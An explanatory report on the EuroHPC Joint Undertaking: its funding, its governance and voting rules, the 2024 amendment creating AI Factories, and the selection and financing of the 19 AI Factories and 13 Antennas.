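# The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking: who leads it and how it selected the EU's AI Factories

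## What EuroHPC is and how the 2024 amendment added AI

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) is an EU body in Luxembourg that buys supercomputers with public money and opens them to researchers, public authorities and companies. Its main members are the European Union, represented by the European Commission, and the Participating States, which in November 2026 were the 27 EU Member States and 12 other countries. The Council of the EU explains in *Boosting AI with supercomputers* that a supercomputer consists of thousands of processors working in parallel, which lets it do calculations that an ordinary computer could not.

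EuroHPC was set up in 2018 to build supercomputers for science and industry. In 2024 the national governments amended its founding law to give it a second task, setting up "AI Factories". Each AI Factory combines a supercomputer suited to AI with a data centre, support services and staff who help users. EuroHPC selected 19 of them between December 2024 and October 2025.

### A pool of European and national money

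A joint undertaking is a legal body the EU uses to run programmes whose cost it wants to share with other funders. Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union provides for such bodies, and the Council of the EU, where national ministers meet, sets up each one by regulation. EuroHPC's current founding law is *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173*. It makes EuroHPC a legal person with its own staff, able to own property, sign contracts and go to court.

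According to the preamble to that law, separate national programmes would duplicate one another and lack critical mass. A joint body could pool funds, buy and operate world-class machines, and pay for research into European technology that might later go into them. The 2021 objectives include a European computing sector "capable of autonomously producing computing technologies and architectures", so independence from foreign suppliers was an aim well before AI became part of EuroHPC's work.

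The 2021 law replaced Regulation 2018/1488, by which the Council had founded EuroHPC in 2018. The EU had started a new budget for 2021 to 2027, with new spending programmes, and EuroHPC's rules had to fit them. The Council now also wanted quantum computers and "exascale" machines, which perform at least 10¹⁸ operations per second, and hoped to reach exascale around 2022 to 2024. EuroHPC has a mandate until the end of 2033 but may launch new calls and tenders only until the end of 2027, or 2028 in justified cases.

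Three EU programmes supply the EU's share of the funding. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150*, an amendment of January 2026, raised the funding ceilings.

| EU programme | Ceiling in 2021 | Ceiling since January 2026 | Use laid down in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon Europe | €900 million | €1,660 million | Research and innovation projects |
| Digital Europe Programme | €1,981.3 million | €2,142.3 million | Buying, upgrading and running machines; skills |
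| Connecting Europe Facility | €200 million | €320 million | Network links between machines and data |
| Total | €3,081.3 million | €4,122.3 million | |

Almost three quarters of the increase is in Horizon Europe, the research programme. The ceiling for Digital Europe, which pays for hardware, rose by only 8%. However, the Council also deleted the paragraphs that had tied each programme's money to the uses listed in the last column.

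The Participating States must together contribute at least as much as the EU, and the private members, which are industry and research associations, must add at least €900 million. Some of the states' share can itself be EU money, because since 2021 a Member State has been able to count money from the EU's regional funds as its own contribution. The preamble to the 2021 regulation ruled this out for the Recovery and Resilience Facility, the EU's pandemic recovery fund. In 2026 the Council of the EU reversed this and let governments use what they had left in that fund for their share of supercomputers and AI Factories, provided they transferred it to EuroHPC by 31 August 2026.

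EuroHPC entrusts each of its machines to a hosting entity, usually a national supercomputing centre, which operates it. Under the 2021 rules, the EU could pay up to half the cost of a "high-end" machine (exascale or better), which EuroHPC then owned outright. For a "mid-range" machine the limit was 35%, and EuroHPC owned it jointly with the host's side. In both cases, EuroHPC allocates a share of the computing time in proportion to the EU's payment, and the host country, or the group of countries behind the host, gets the rest.

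By July 2024, the Joint Undertaking had procured nine supercomputers in this way, according to EuroHPC JU (2024). Three of them then ranked among the ten most powerful in the world: LUMI in Finland, Leonardo in Italy and MareNostrum 5 in Spain. In November 2023, ERA Portal Austria (2023) reported that two exascale machines, JUPITER and Jules Verne, were still to come.

### From a speech to a regulation in ten months

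The AI initiative started from these machines. In her State of the Union address on 13 September 2023, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen promised a measure to "open up our high-performance computers to AI start-ups" (Agence Europe, *Ursula von der Leyen announces forthcoming initiative to open up EU high-performance*). She argued that Europe should use its lead, crediting it with "three of the five most powerful supercomputers in the world", according to Sifted's *EU will allow European AI startups to use supercomputers*. That was a stronger claim than EuroHPC's own count the following July, which put three in the top ten. Thierry Breton, then the commissioner for the internal market, wrote in his blog post *EU leadership in trustworthy AI* that developers of the most advanced models need large amounts of computing power and that the public supercomputers were among Europe's biggest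 assets.

In November 2023 the European Commission and EuroHPC announced plans to give AI start-ups wider access to existing supercomputers. The Commission's announcement, *Commission opens access to EU supercomputers to speed up artificial intelligence development*, included a promise to amend EuroHPC's founding law so that this access would last.

The European Commission proposed the amendment on 24 January 2024 in its *Proposal for a Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2024). It requested no new money from the EU budget. EuroHPC was to fund the AI Factories by redeploying its existing funds, so at first AI competed with EuroHPC's other work for the same money. The Commission also carried out no impact assessment or stakeholder consultation, saying that it was only amending an existing regulation. That is a weak reason, since the amendment gave a new line of work to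 a body with a budget in the billions.

The Council alone decides on laws setting up or changing joint undertakings, after asking for the opinions of the directly elected European Parliament and the European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body. Neither opinion binds it. Other EU laws often need the Parliament's agreement as well as the Council's, as the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, did. The committee gave its opinion on 20 March 2024. On 24 April the Parliament backed the proposal by 525 votes to 32, with 21 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *EuroHPC initiative for start-ups to boost European leadership in trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

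The Council of the EU's note to ministers, *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards an EuroHPC initiative* (2024), records that every member state's delegation supported the compromise text at technical level and that the national ambassadors endorsed it on 8 May. Ministers reached political agreement on 23 May, and the Council adopted the regulation on 17 June. It entered into force on 9 July 2024, less than six months after the Commission proposed it.

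Von der Leyen had spoken of start-ups, and the Commission's draft had already added researchers. The Council changed the draft to give research slightly more weight. The draft had the AI Factories develop Europe's "innovation capabilities" in AI, while the final text has "research and innovation capabilities". The Council also added a promise of "fair access opportunities". In a press release that IEU Monitoring (2024) republished, the Walloon minister Willy Borsus named a push for AI start-ups and a stronger "technological autonomy" for the EU among the aims. The Commission had also cited technological sovereignty and the needs of start-ups to justify its proposal.

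### What the amendment changed

The final text is the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards an EuroHPC initiative* (2024), officially Regulation 2024/1732. It gives EuroHPC the new objective of developing and operating AI Factories in support of a competitive European AI "ecosystem". (The preamble counts this as the seventh objective, while in the article itself it is the eighth on the list.)

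Two definitions carry most of the weight. An AI-optimised supercomputer is one "designed primarily for training large scale, general-purpose" AI models and emerging AI applications. An AI Factory is an entity, in one place or spread over several, that provides a computing service for AI. It must have:

- an AI-optimised supercomputer, or an AI partition (a section set aside for AI) of another supercomputer;
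- an associated data centre;
- dedicated access and AI-oriented support services;
- a role in attracting and training people who can use such machines for AI.

The Council of the EU set no minimum performance or number of AI chips in either definition, whereas an exascale machine has to reach a stated speed. A wide range of sites can therefore be called AI Factories, and the meaning of "large scale" remains open. In the preamble to the 2026 amendment, the Council expected even the most advanced AI Factories to develop "mainly middle-range AI models".

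The work of the AI Factories forms a new "pillar", the founding law's word for a field of activity. EuroHPC may buy AI-optimised machines and add AI capabilities to those it has, but most of the pillar concerns services. The factories are to help users develop algorithms, adapt programs to run on many processors at once, and train, test and validate their models. They are also to train specialists, cooperate with one another and make their services accessible across Europe. The Council of the EU named health, climate change, robotics and automated driving as examples of fields for large applications.

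EuroHPC buys and owns the AI-optimised supercomputers, although the EU pays at most 50% each of the purchase and operating costs. The host's country, or the group of countries behind the host, pays the rest. Operating costs expressly include the AI support services, so EU money can pay for people who advise start-ups as well as for electricity and maintenance.

Suppose a machine costs €100 million to buy and €60 million to run over its life. The EU may pay up to €80 million. EuroHPC allocates half the computing time if the EU pays that much, and 30% if it pays €48 million. EuroHPC may hand the machine over to the host no earlier than five years after it passes its acceptance test, and the host must pay for its remaining value. EuroHPC may also sell the machine, or scrap it and split the scrapping cost equally with the host.

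This improved the terms for host countries. Under the 2021 rules, only exascale machines qualified for the 50% rate, and smaller ones got 35%. AI-optimised machines now qualify for 50% at any size.

The European Commission justified the amendment by saying that tailored support for large-scale AI was "not feasible under the current Regulation". In the explanatory part of the same document, it wrote more cautiously that the existing law did not "specifically foresee" such support. The second wording is more accurate, because the 2021 law already opened EuroHPC's machines to companies and allowed small firms free computing time, where appropriate, for their own innovation. But the law had no category of machine for AI and no budget line for the related services, and it tightly restricted hosts that wanted more or newer equipment.

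One of those limits was that a country hosting a high-end or mid-range supercomputer had to wait at least five years from its selection before it could bid for the next generation. The Council left this rule unchanged. But the rule covers only those two types, and the amendment lists AI-optimised supercomputers as a separate type. On the rule's wording, a country that already had a EuroHPC machine could therefore bid for an AI-optimised one without waiting.

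The 2024 amendment removed the limits on upgrades. Under the 2021 law, a host could apply for an upgrade only once, between one and three years after its selection. The upgrade could cost no more than 30% of the machine's original purchase price, and the EU could pay up to 35% of the upgrade's cost. For a machine that had cost €100 million, the upgrade could cost at most €30 million, of which the EU could pay at most €10.5 million. The EU could spend no more than €150 million on all upgrades from 2021 to 2027.

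Hosts also had three years to apply for an upgrade, counted from their selection rather than from the day the machine started work. The European Commission said the pandemic and the chip shortage had delayed EuroHPC's machines by up to two years, so a host could use up most of that time waiting for delivery. The Commission argued that upgrading machines with years of life left would cost much less than buying new ones that were powerful enough. The Council removed the time limit, the once-only rule and both spending caps. The EU now pays the same percentage of an upgrade as it paid of the original machine, but reduces the purchase part in line with the machine's remaining life.

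An existing host can also become an AI Factory with the machine it already has. It answers a call for expression of interest, and EuroHPC's Governing Board, on which the Commission and the Participating States sit, selects from the applicants. The host must show that its supercomputer has "enough computing resources" for training large general-purpose models, again with no figure given, and provide the full range of support required of an AI Factory. This route is missing from the Commission's summary of its own proposal but appears in the compromise text that the ambassadors endorsed in May 2024. The route let a centre start work as an AI Factory without waiting for EuroHPC to buy and install a new machine.

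## Who decides: the Governing Board, the Commission and the Executive Director

A centre becomes an AI Factory only if the Governing Board selects it, and no Board decision passes without the European Commission's vote. The Executive Director prepares the Board's decisions and carries them out but has no vote. The Council of the EU set out these powers in the Statutes, an annex to EuroHPC's 2021 founding law.

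The 2024 amendment did not change the Statutes, so the Board selects hosts for AI-optimised supercomputers by the same vote it uses for other machines. In January 2026 the Council of the EU added voting rules for AI Gigafactories, which are much larger and mostly private computing sites, and kept the existing majorities.

### The Board and its chair

The Commission and the Participating States each appoint one representative to the Governing Board, which had 40 members in November 2026. Twelve of them represent countries outside the EU, including the United Kingdom, Israel and Canada, according to the member list in EuroHPC JU's *Governing Board*.

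The Board is responsible for strategy and funding, and for any task that the Statutes do not assign to anyone else. It also decides many details. EuroHPC JU's *Documents*, the register of its publications, lists seven Board decisions posted on 17 November 2026 alone. In them the Board launched two tenders for supercomputers, cancelled another, appointed an accounting officer, approved projects for "extreme scale" computing time, and amended the year's work programme and budget for the eighth and ninth times.

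The Board elects its chair for two years and may extend the mandate once. Rafał Duczmal, a physicist by training, took over from Herbert Zeisel in October 2023. As an adviser for Poland, he had worked on the drafting of the first EuroHPC regulation in 2018, and he had sat on the Board since its first meeting that November, according to EuroHPC JU (2023). The Board re-elected him at its 50th meeting in autumn 2025, according to EuroHPC JU's *Press releases*, so his second and last term runs until autumn 2027.

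Duczmal works for Poland's National Centre for Research and Development, a state agency that supports innovation. In February 2026 he also became the Polish science minister's plenipotentiary for key digital technologies, according to CYBERSEC Forum's *Rafał Duczmal*. Mariusz Sterzel now holds Poland's own seat on the Board. The chair runs the meetings, signs the decisions and represents the Board elsewhere, but has no casting vote under the Statutes.

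The Statutes reserve the post of vice-chair for the Commission's representative, currently Thomas Skordas. They set no separate term, so he holds the post for as long as he represents the Commission.

### Counting the votes

The Board has to seek consensus first and votes only if that fails. The Commission's representative votes on behalf of the EU, which always has 50% of the voting rights and cannot split them, even if it pays only 30% of a machine's cost. The states hold the other half, and how they share it depends on the decision.

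| Decision | States with a vote | Needed on top of the Union's vote | States that can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Director, administrative budget, conditions of access to supercomputers | All 39, equally | 20 states | 20 states |
| Plans for buying machines, calls for hosts, selection of hosts | The 27 EU Member States | 15 states with 65% of the population | 13 states, or any group with more than 35% of the population |
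| Launch and award of a machine's tender; its transfer, sale or scrapping | States that contribute to that machine, in proportion | At least half of the states' votes | Any state or group with more than half of those votes |
| Research, skills and network projects | All 39 equally, then the 27 Member States | 22 of the 39, then 15 Member States with 65% of the population | 18 of the 39, 13 Member States, or Member States with more than 35% of the population |
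| Gigafactory calls, selection and access | The 27 EU Member States | 15 states with 65% of the population | 13 states, or any group with more than 35% of the population |

A country's absence has the same effect as a no vote, because the voting thresholds count absent members. A member that does not pay what it has promised loses its vote until it pays.

Choosing a host site requires the support of at least 55% of the 27 Member States, so the Commission needs 15 governments on its side. Germany, France and Italy together have well over 35% of the EU's population, so they could block a site by themselves. In the Council of the EU, it takes at least four countries to block a decision on population grounds. The Statutes contain no such condition, which makes the large countries stronger on the Board than in the Council. This voting rule is part of the legal basis for EuroHPC JU's *Decision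 of the Governing Board of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking No 42/2024* (2024), which concerns the host of the second high-end supercomputer.

The 12 non-EU members therefore have no vote on where a supercomputer goes or on the part of the work programme that covers purchases. The Board can use that part to limit which suppliers may bid for an AI-optimised supercomputer, on grounds of security or the EU's strategic autonomy. The Council of the European Union (2024) wrote this power into the amendment that created the AI Factories. The Commission and 15 governments with enough population between them could use it even if everyone else objected.

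The 2024 amendment requires the Board to set special conditions for the AI machines, including dedicated access for start-ups and small firms. All 39 states, including those outside the EU, vote equally on access conditions for supercomputers. The United Kingdom and Germany therefore each have about 1.3% of the total vote on who may use the Union's share of an AI Factory's computing time. The United Kingdom has no vote on which city gets the factory.

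In decisions on tenders, each funder's share of the votes matches its share of the funding. If the EU pays half of a €100 million machine and three countries pay €30 million, €15 million and €5 million, the EU has 50 of the 100 votes and the countries have 30, 15 and 5. A tender needs 75 votes. The EU and the largest of the three contributors have 80 together, so they can approve it even if the other two object. The EU and the two smaller contributors have only 70, so the largest can block it. Countries outside the EU also get votes on tenders if they contribute. When a single country pays the whole national share, its government and the Commission decide on the tender, and the other 38 states have no vote.

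For Gigafactories, the Council of the EU mostly copied the rule for host sites. The Union and a qualified majority of Member States approve the calls, select the consortia and approve framework contracts for scarce parts such as advanced AI processors. They also set the conditions for using the Union's share of the computing time, so non-EU members do not have the equal vote on access that they have for supercomputers.

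The countries that pay lose influence over purchasing as well. A Gigafactory's private consortium either includes its technology suppliers or selects them itself, so the Board has no tender to award. Voting by contribution, with the same 75% threshold, applies only to decisions about the site's "public governance body", which consists of the Commission and the states that fund the site. The consortium needs the body's approval for a change of ownership or strategic purpose, and for access agreements with non-EU entities that might raise security concerns.

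### The Commission's other levers

DG CONNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy, acts for the Union in EuroHPC. The responsible commissioner is Henna Virkkunen, whose portfolio includes technological sovereignty. According to a European Commission job notice (2026), the department's high-performance computing unit is in Luxembourg, where EuroHPC is also based.

The Commission's half of the votes lets it block the Board's decisions, but it has more power over the Executive Director. The Commission draws up the list of candidates after consulting the other members, and the Board can appoint only someone on that list. Near the end of the director's term, the Commission assesses his performance, and the Board may then extend the term only if the Commission proposes it. Dismissal also needs a proposal from the Commission, so the 39 governments cannot remove the director without its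 support.

The Commission cannot impose a director either, because an appointment needs the votes of 20 states. However, it may fill a vacancy with one of its own officials, who takes on all the director's duties, and the Statutes don't limit how long that official may serve. If governments reject every candidate on the list, a Commission official could end up running EuroHPC, so they have a reason to settle for one of the candidates.

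Changes to EuroHPC's law also start with DG CONNECT, because the Council can amend it only on a proposal from the Commission. A member can suggest a change, and the Board may forward the request to the Commission. Governments do revise the Commission's proposals. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025) describes how national officials changed the Gigafactory proposal in six working-party meetings between July and November 2025. They revised the procurement rules, allowed Gigafactories spread over several sites and countries, tightened the conditions for companies from non-participating countries, and adjusted the Board's voting rights.

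The Parliament had much less influence on that text. It approved the proposal with amendments and asked the Council to notify it of any departure from them (European Parliament, 2025). As in 2024, it could not require the Council to adopt the amendments.

### Anders Dam Jensen

Anders Dam Jensen has been Executive Director since September 2020. He has a master's degree in engineering and an MBA from the Technical University of Denmark. He began as an engineer at Symbol Technologies, where he worked on early versions of the wireless standard behind Wi-Fi. He then became IT director of the cargo airline Cargolux. According to *EuroHPC Executive Director Talks Europe's Supercomputing Future* (Conway, 2023), he was instrumental in turning Cargolux's IT department into a separate company, CHAMP Cargosystems.

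In 2011 Jensen moved to NATO, where he was responsible for all information and IT services and for one of the largest classified networks in Europe, according to EuroHPC JU's *Anders Dam Jensen*. The biography mentions a "lifelong interest in supercomputers", but his jobs before EuroHPC were in networks and large IT organisations, not in scientific computing or AI. That experience is useful for a post that consists largely of buying machines and managing contracts.

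He arrived as EuroHPC became independent. On 24 September 2020 the Joint Undertaking became solely responsible for its operations and could implement its own budget, according to ETP4HPC's *The EuroHPC JU is now running under its own steam* (2020). ETP4HPC is an association of supercomputing companies and research centres and one of EuroHPC's private members.

It is less clear when Jensen will leave. The Statutes allow a four-year term and one extension of up to four years, after which the director may not compete for the post again. Jensen began under the 2018 regulation, and the 2021 law let him serve the rest of that term. If that term was also four years, it ended in September 2024, and an extension could last until September 2028 at the latest. No decision extending his term has come to light, but there presumably was one, because he was still opening meetings as Executive Director in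 June 2026.

#### What he can do alone

The Executive Director is EuroHPC's legal representative. He runs the office, implements the budget, signs grant agreements and procurement contracts, and monitors how hosts operate the machines. He can allocate computing time in emergencies, within the Board's access policy. The Statutes require him to work "with complete independence within the powers assigned" to him, but most of those powers involve preparing or carrying out Board decisions.

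EuroHPC received only one application to host its second high-end supercomputer, and independent experts found that it met the threshold. Jensen, the Executive Director, proposed the applicant to the Board on 15 June 2023, and the Board approved it and set the maximum EU funding, according to EuroHPC JU's *Decision 13/2023* (2023). The director controls what reaches the Board and in what form, but in this case he had little to decide because the only application was eligible and had passed the experts' evaluation.

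He also drafts the annual work programme, using activities proposed by the advisory groups and spending estimates proposed by the Commission and the Participating States.

For the AI Factories, the Board also left the Executive Director and the hosts little room to negotiate. On 20 December 2024 it asked him to conclude a hosting agreement with each selected host within one month of telling the host the result (EuroHPC JU, 2024). It attached model agreements for new AI-optimised machines and for AI upgrades of existing ones. Any departure from the model agreement for new hosts needs the Board's prior approval.

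#### What he says about AI Factories and sovereignty

In public, Jensen presents the AI Factories and European independence as parts of the same effort. According to EuroCC Greece's summary, *HPCwire Interview EuroHPC JU Executive Director Anders Jensen on Europe's HPC Momentum*, he told the trade publication HPCwire that JUPITER, the exascale machine in Germany, demonstrated Europe's commitment to digital sovereignty through its architecture, energy efficiency and European-developed technologies. The HPC-AI Leadership Organization's podcast episode *Anders Jensen on Europe’s Exascale Moment* covered the same themes, as well as RISC-V, an open standard for designing processors. The abstract of his 25 June 2026 conference talk, *Delivering Europe’s Digital Sovereignty* (2026), again lists technological sovereignty and global competitiveness as EuroHPC's aims.

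These statements come from a chief executive promoting his organisation, so they are better evidence of its priorities than of its results. For example, only 19 of the 32 "hubs" that offer AI-optimised computing in the Greek summary are AI Factories. The other 13 are AI Factory Antennas, national support centres that have no new EuroHPC machine and rely on an AI Factory in another country.

### Industry, scientists and users

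Companies have no vote on the Board. They take part through three private members, which EuroHPC JU (2024) lists as ETP4HPC, BDVA/DAIRO (the data and AI association) and the European Quantum Industry Consortium. The chairs of these associations attend Board meetings as observers.

The private members have more influence earlier in the process, when they write the first draft of EuroHPC's research agenda. An Industrial and Scientific Advisory Board combines the draft with plans for infrastructure and skills to form a multiannual programme, and the director bases the annual work programme on it. Industry has therefore helped to define the research topics before the governments vote.

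The advisory board consists of three groups:

- The Research and Innovation Advisory Group has up to twelve members. The private members appoint up to six and the Governing Board up to six.
- The Infrastructure Advisory Group advises on buying and running machines. The Governing Board appoints all twelve members.
- The Quantum Technologies Advisory Group dates from the 2026 amendment and has the same balance of appointments as the research group.

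The Governing Board appointed new members to the advisory groups on 24 April 2026, and the groups elected their chairs on 8 June, according to EuroHPC JU (2026). Each group has twelve members and twelve observers, with two-year mandates. The quantum group exists because EuroHPC was taking over calls for quantum research and needed the expertise, as EuroHPC JU (2026) explained in January. The Council of the EU did not create an AI group in 2024 or 2026, so groups with a wider remit advise on AI Factories.

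A committee of ten volunteers coordinates a forum for users. In November 2026 all ten came from universities, research organisations or a weather service, and none from a start-up. The Access Resource Committee, which helps EuroHPC prioritise applications for computing time, is somewhat broader. It has two members for industry and two for AI, alongside specialists in fields such as chemistry and climate.

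### Audits and the money for staff

The director reports to the Board every year on spending, tenders and the use of the supercomputers. EuroHPC JU posted its activity report for 2025 on 23 November 2026. The director also sends a report on budgetary and financial management to the Parliament, the Council and the European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor. The EU's anti-fraud office and public prosecutor may investigate, and anyone affected by a EuroHPC decision can complain to the European Ombudsman.

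Much of the remaining scrutiny comes from the Commission. Its internal auditor has the same powers over EuroHPC as over the Commission's own departments. The Commission also carries out the interim and final evaluations of the Joint Undertaking. Independent experts must assist with the interim evaluation, and the Commission must publish the results. But the Commission proposed the programme it is evaluating, and every Board decision needed its vote, so the Court of Auditors is the more independent check on how EuroHPC manages its money.

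Staffing is an obvious subject for an audit, because EuroHPC's work has grown faster than the money to administer it. In 2021 the Council of the EU capped EuroHPC's administrative costs, including staff, at €92 million, or about €7 million a year if spread evenly until the end of 2033. Since then the Council has added AI Factories, Gigafactories and a full quantum programme, and has raised the ceiling on the EU's contribution by a third. The cap is still €92 million, so it has fallen from 3.0% of the EU's maximum contribution to 2.2%.

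## How the 19 AI Factories were selected and paid for

The Finnish computing centre CSC was one of the first applicants for an AI Factory. Applications were due on 4 November 2024, and the Governing Board chose CSC five weeks later. EuroHPC did not announce the contract for the new supercomputer, LUMI-AI, until 31 August 2026, and it will not be open to users until 2027. At most of the other sites, selection also took much less time than buying the machine.

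### One application from start to finish

The selection procedure began on 25 July 2024, when the Board added AI Factories to EuroHPC's work programme. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking amends its Work Programme* (2024) sets out two tracks, and EuroHPC opened a call for each on 10 September. One call was for centres that already hosted a EuroHPC supercomputer and wanted to build an AI Factory around it. The other, which CSC used, was for centres that wanted a new AI-optimised supercomputer or an AI upgrade. Applicants under either call could also request an experimental platform, a system for testing European technologies that might later go into their supercomputers.

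Both calls were to stay open until 31 December 2025, with a cut-off every three months, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking Launches AI Factories Calls* (2024). At each cut-off, EuroHPC would evaluate the applications received by then. Three weeks before the first cut-off, the Board made "technical adjustments" to the call that CSC was using and decided not to give applicants more time (EuroHPC JU's Decision No 59/2024).

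A panel of independent experts assessed the applications, according to the Commission's notice *Commission receives seven proposals for AI Factories*. The 2024 amendment has five criteria specific to AI Factories:

- a link between the supercomputer and a data centre;
- plans for serving AI start-ups;
- the quality of the team;
- plans for cooperating with other AI Factories;
- plans for developing talent.

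None of the five is about computing power, so a small site with good support staff could do well on them.

The Board then approved the hosts for new and upgraded machines on 9 December 2024, according to EuroHPC JU's Decision No 67/2024. Approval required the support of the Commission and a qualified majority of Member States. The hosting agreement came next, followed by the tender. EuroHPC launched the tender for LUMI-AI in May 2025 and chose Bull as the manufacturer.

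A host with a new or upgraded machine can get two EU grants on top of the purchase money, one for running the machine and one for the AI Factory's services. A host that keeps its existing machine gets only the services grant. Whoever owns the original supercomputer also owns the upgrade.

### Three rounds

The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) lists the hosts and machines of the first 13 AI Factories, and EuroHPC JU (2025) announced the other six. Akin's *EuroHPC Announces Further Locations for AI Factories* (2025) lists the cities of the second-round sites.

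| Selected | Country | AI Factory | Host | City | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2024 | Finland | LUMI AI Factory | CSC | Kajaani | New (LUMI-AI) |
| Dec 2024 | Germany | HammerHAI | High-Performance Computing Center Stuttgart | Stuttgart | New |
| Dec 2024 | Greece | Pharos | GRNET | Athens | Already ordered (Daedalus) |
| Dec 2024 | Italy | IT4LIA | CINECA | Bologna | New |
| Dec 2024 | Luxembourg | Luxembourg AI Factory | LuxProvide | Bissen | New (MeluXina-AI) |
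| Dec 2024 | Spain | BSC AI Factory | Barcelona Supercomputing Center | Barcelona | Upgrade of MareNostrum 5 |
| Dec 2024 | Sweden | Mimer | NAISS, Linköping University | Linköping | New |
| Mar 2025 | Austria | AI:AT | Advanced Computing Austria | Vienna | New |
| Mar 2025 | Bulgaria | BRAIN++ | Sofia Tech Park | Sofia | New (Discoverer++) |
| Mar 2025 | France | AI Factory France | GENCI | Bruyères-le-Châtel | Already planned (Alice Recoque) |
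| Mar 2025 | Germany | JUPITER AI Factory | Jülich Supercomputing Centre | Jülich | Already ordered (JUPITER) |
| Mar 2025 | Poland | PIAST | Poznań Supercomputing and Networking Center | Poznań | New |
| Mar 2025 | Slovenia | SLAIF | Institute of Information Science | Maribor | New, replacing Vega |
| Oct 2025 | Czechia | CZAI | VSB–Technical University of Ostrava | Ostrava | New (KarolAIna) |
| Oct 2025 | Lithuania | LitAI | Vilnius University | Vilnius | New |
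| Oct 2025 | Netherlands | NLAIF | AIFNL Foundation | Amsterdam (see below) | New |
| Oct 2025 | Poland | Gaia | Cyfronet AGH | Kraków | New |
| Oct 2025 | Romania | RO AI Factory | ICI Bucharest | Bucharest | New |
| Oct 2025 | Spain | 1HealthAI | Galicia Supercomputing Center | A Sionlla | New |

The location of the Dutch AI Factory is uncertain. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Update*, a set of slides from January 2026, places it at SURF in Amsterdam, but the official host is the AIFNL Foundation, and SURF is one of its partners.

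Fifteen of the 19 sites get a new supercomputer and Barcelona gets an upgrade. The other three rely on machines that were already part of EuroHPC's plans. They were selected through the call for "existing" hosts, a term EuroHPC interpreted broadly. Daedalus was still under construction when the Board selected Greece, and EuroHPC was still buying Alice Recoque when it selected France. ERA Portal Austria's *EuroHPC JU selects 6 additional AI Factories* (2025) adds that Jülich, Barcelona and the Galician site will each have an experimental platform. Finland's platform uses a quantum computer.

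EuroHPC received seven applications in the first round and selected all of them. The Spanish application may have been late. A week after the deadline, Agence Europe's *Commission examines seven applications to set up European “AI factories”* described it as "due to be submitted shortly", though the Commission already counted seven applications.

For the second and third rounds, EuroHPC announced the winners but does not appear to have published the number of applications, the experts' scores, a ranking or the names of unsuccessful centres. By contrast, its Decision No 41/2025, on a call for international cooperation on AI Factories, includes the number of proposals and a ranking list. Without the same information for these two rounds, outsiders cannot tell whether the experts picked the best bids or the Board accepted every bid that met the minimum standard.

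The third round also ran late. In April 2025, Connected Automated Driving's *New AI factories sites selected across the EU* (2025) gave the next cut-off as 2 May, but the round closed on 30 June. The Board then took more than three months to announce its choice, compared with about six weeks in the second round. There has been no fourth round.

### The 13 Antennas

EuroHPC opened a separate call for Antennas in April 2025 (EuroHPC JU, 2025) and selected 13 in October. Antennas give their users secure remote access to a partner factory's supercomputer, as the European Commission's *EU announces AI Factories Antennas across Member States and partner countries* explains. Some have more than one partner. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories* lists these links:

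- **Finland:** Iceland, Latvia and Switzerland
- **Greece:** Cyprus, Malta, North Macedonia and Serbia
- **Italy:** Serbia and Switzerland
- **Germany:** Belgium and Hungary (with Jülich), the United Kingdom (with Stuttgart)
- **Luxembourg and France:** Ireland
- **Sweden:** Switzerland
- **Austria:** Slovakia

The remaining Antenna is in Moldova.

### What the announced sums cover

The 2024 calls came with up to €800 million of EU money for machines and up to €180 million for services and experimental platforms. EuroHPC capped the EU's payment at €200 million per machine, but could raise this if money was left over. For services, the cap was €15 million per factory for up to three years. EuroHPC set aside €120 million for services, enough for eight factories at the full rate. The European Commission (2024) expected Member States to match the EU's total of close to €1 billion.

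The sums announced for each round combine EU and national money.

| Round | Factories | Announced total | Average per factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 7 | about €1.5 billion | €214 million |
| March 2025 | 6 | about €485 million | €81 million |
| October 2025 | 6 | over €500 million | €83 million |

According to EUbusiness, the EU was to provide half of the first sum. The second figure comes from Agence Europe's *EU boosts its artificial intelligence development capacity through new AI factories*, and the third from a Commission notice republished as EU Reporter's *EU expands network of AI Factories, strengthening its ‘AI Continent' ambition*. TechCentral.ie's *EU invests nearly €500m in new AI factories* (2025) puts the third figure slightly lower, at more than €497 million.

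The same Commission notice puts the total for all the factories and Antennas at more than €2.6 billion. If the EU pays half of that, its share is €1.3 billion, a third more than the 2024 calls offered. Either EuroHPC has found extra money since then or the participating countries are paying more than half.

EuroHPC's January 2026 slides give a much larger figure, "around EUR 10 billion" for 2021 to 2027, which covers supercomputing infrastructure in general as well as AI Factories. The factories and Antennas account for only about a quarter of it. The slides also list €1.23 billion for buying EuroHPC's earlier machines and upgrades. They don't break down the remaining €6 billion or more, some of which is presumably for running costs.

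LUMI-AI shows how the costs are shared at one site. The contract is worth €387.8 million and covers purchase, delivery, installation and maintenance, according to EuroHPC JU (2026). EuroHPC pays half, €193.9 million, which is just below the cap. Finland, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Norway and Poland pay the other half. Norway is contributing €20.4 million, according to Sigma2's *Norway joins LUMI-AI, Europe's new AI supercomputer* (2026). If all of it goes towards the contract, Norway is paying 10.5% of the national half and 5.3% of the total.

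This contract equals more than a quarter of the €1.5 billion announced for all seven first-round sites. Sweden's Mimer, from the same round, has a five-year contract worth €30 million (Milburn, 2026), a thirteenth of the Finnish sum. With contracts this different, the average of €214 million per site is a poor guide to what any one site gets. The announced totals also include operation and services, so the contracts should add up to less.

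### What EuroHPC had bought by late 2026

EuroHPC expected to deploy the first round's new machines by the end of 2026, according to Data Center Dynamics' *EuroHPC JU names seven AI factory hosting sites*. It did not sign the five contracts until 2026. The latest known stage for each site is below.

| Machine or site | Selected | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| JUPITER | Mar 2025 | Running |
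| Daedalus | Dec 2024 | Under installation in January 2026 |
| MareNostrum 5 upgrade | Dec 2024 | In procurement in January 2026 |
| HammerHAI | Dec 2024 | Contract March 2026; start planned for second half of 2026 |
| Mimer | Dec 2024 | Contract April 2026; installation planned for 2026 |
| IT4LIA | Dec 2024 | Contract April 2026 |
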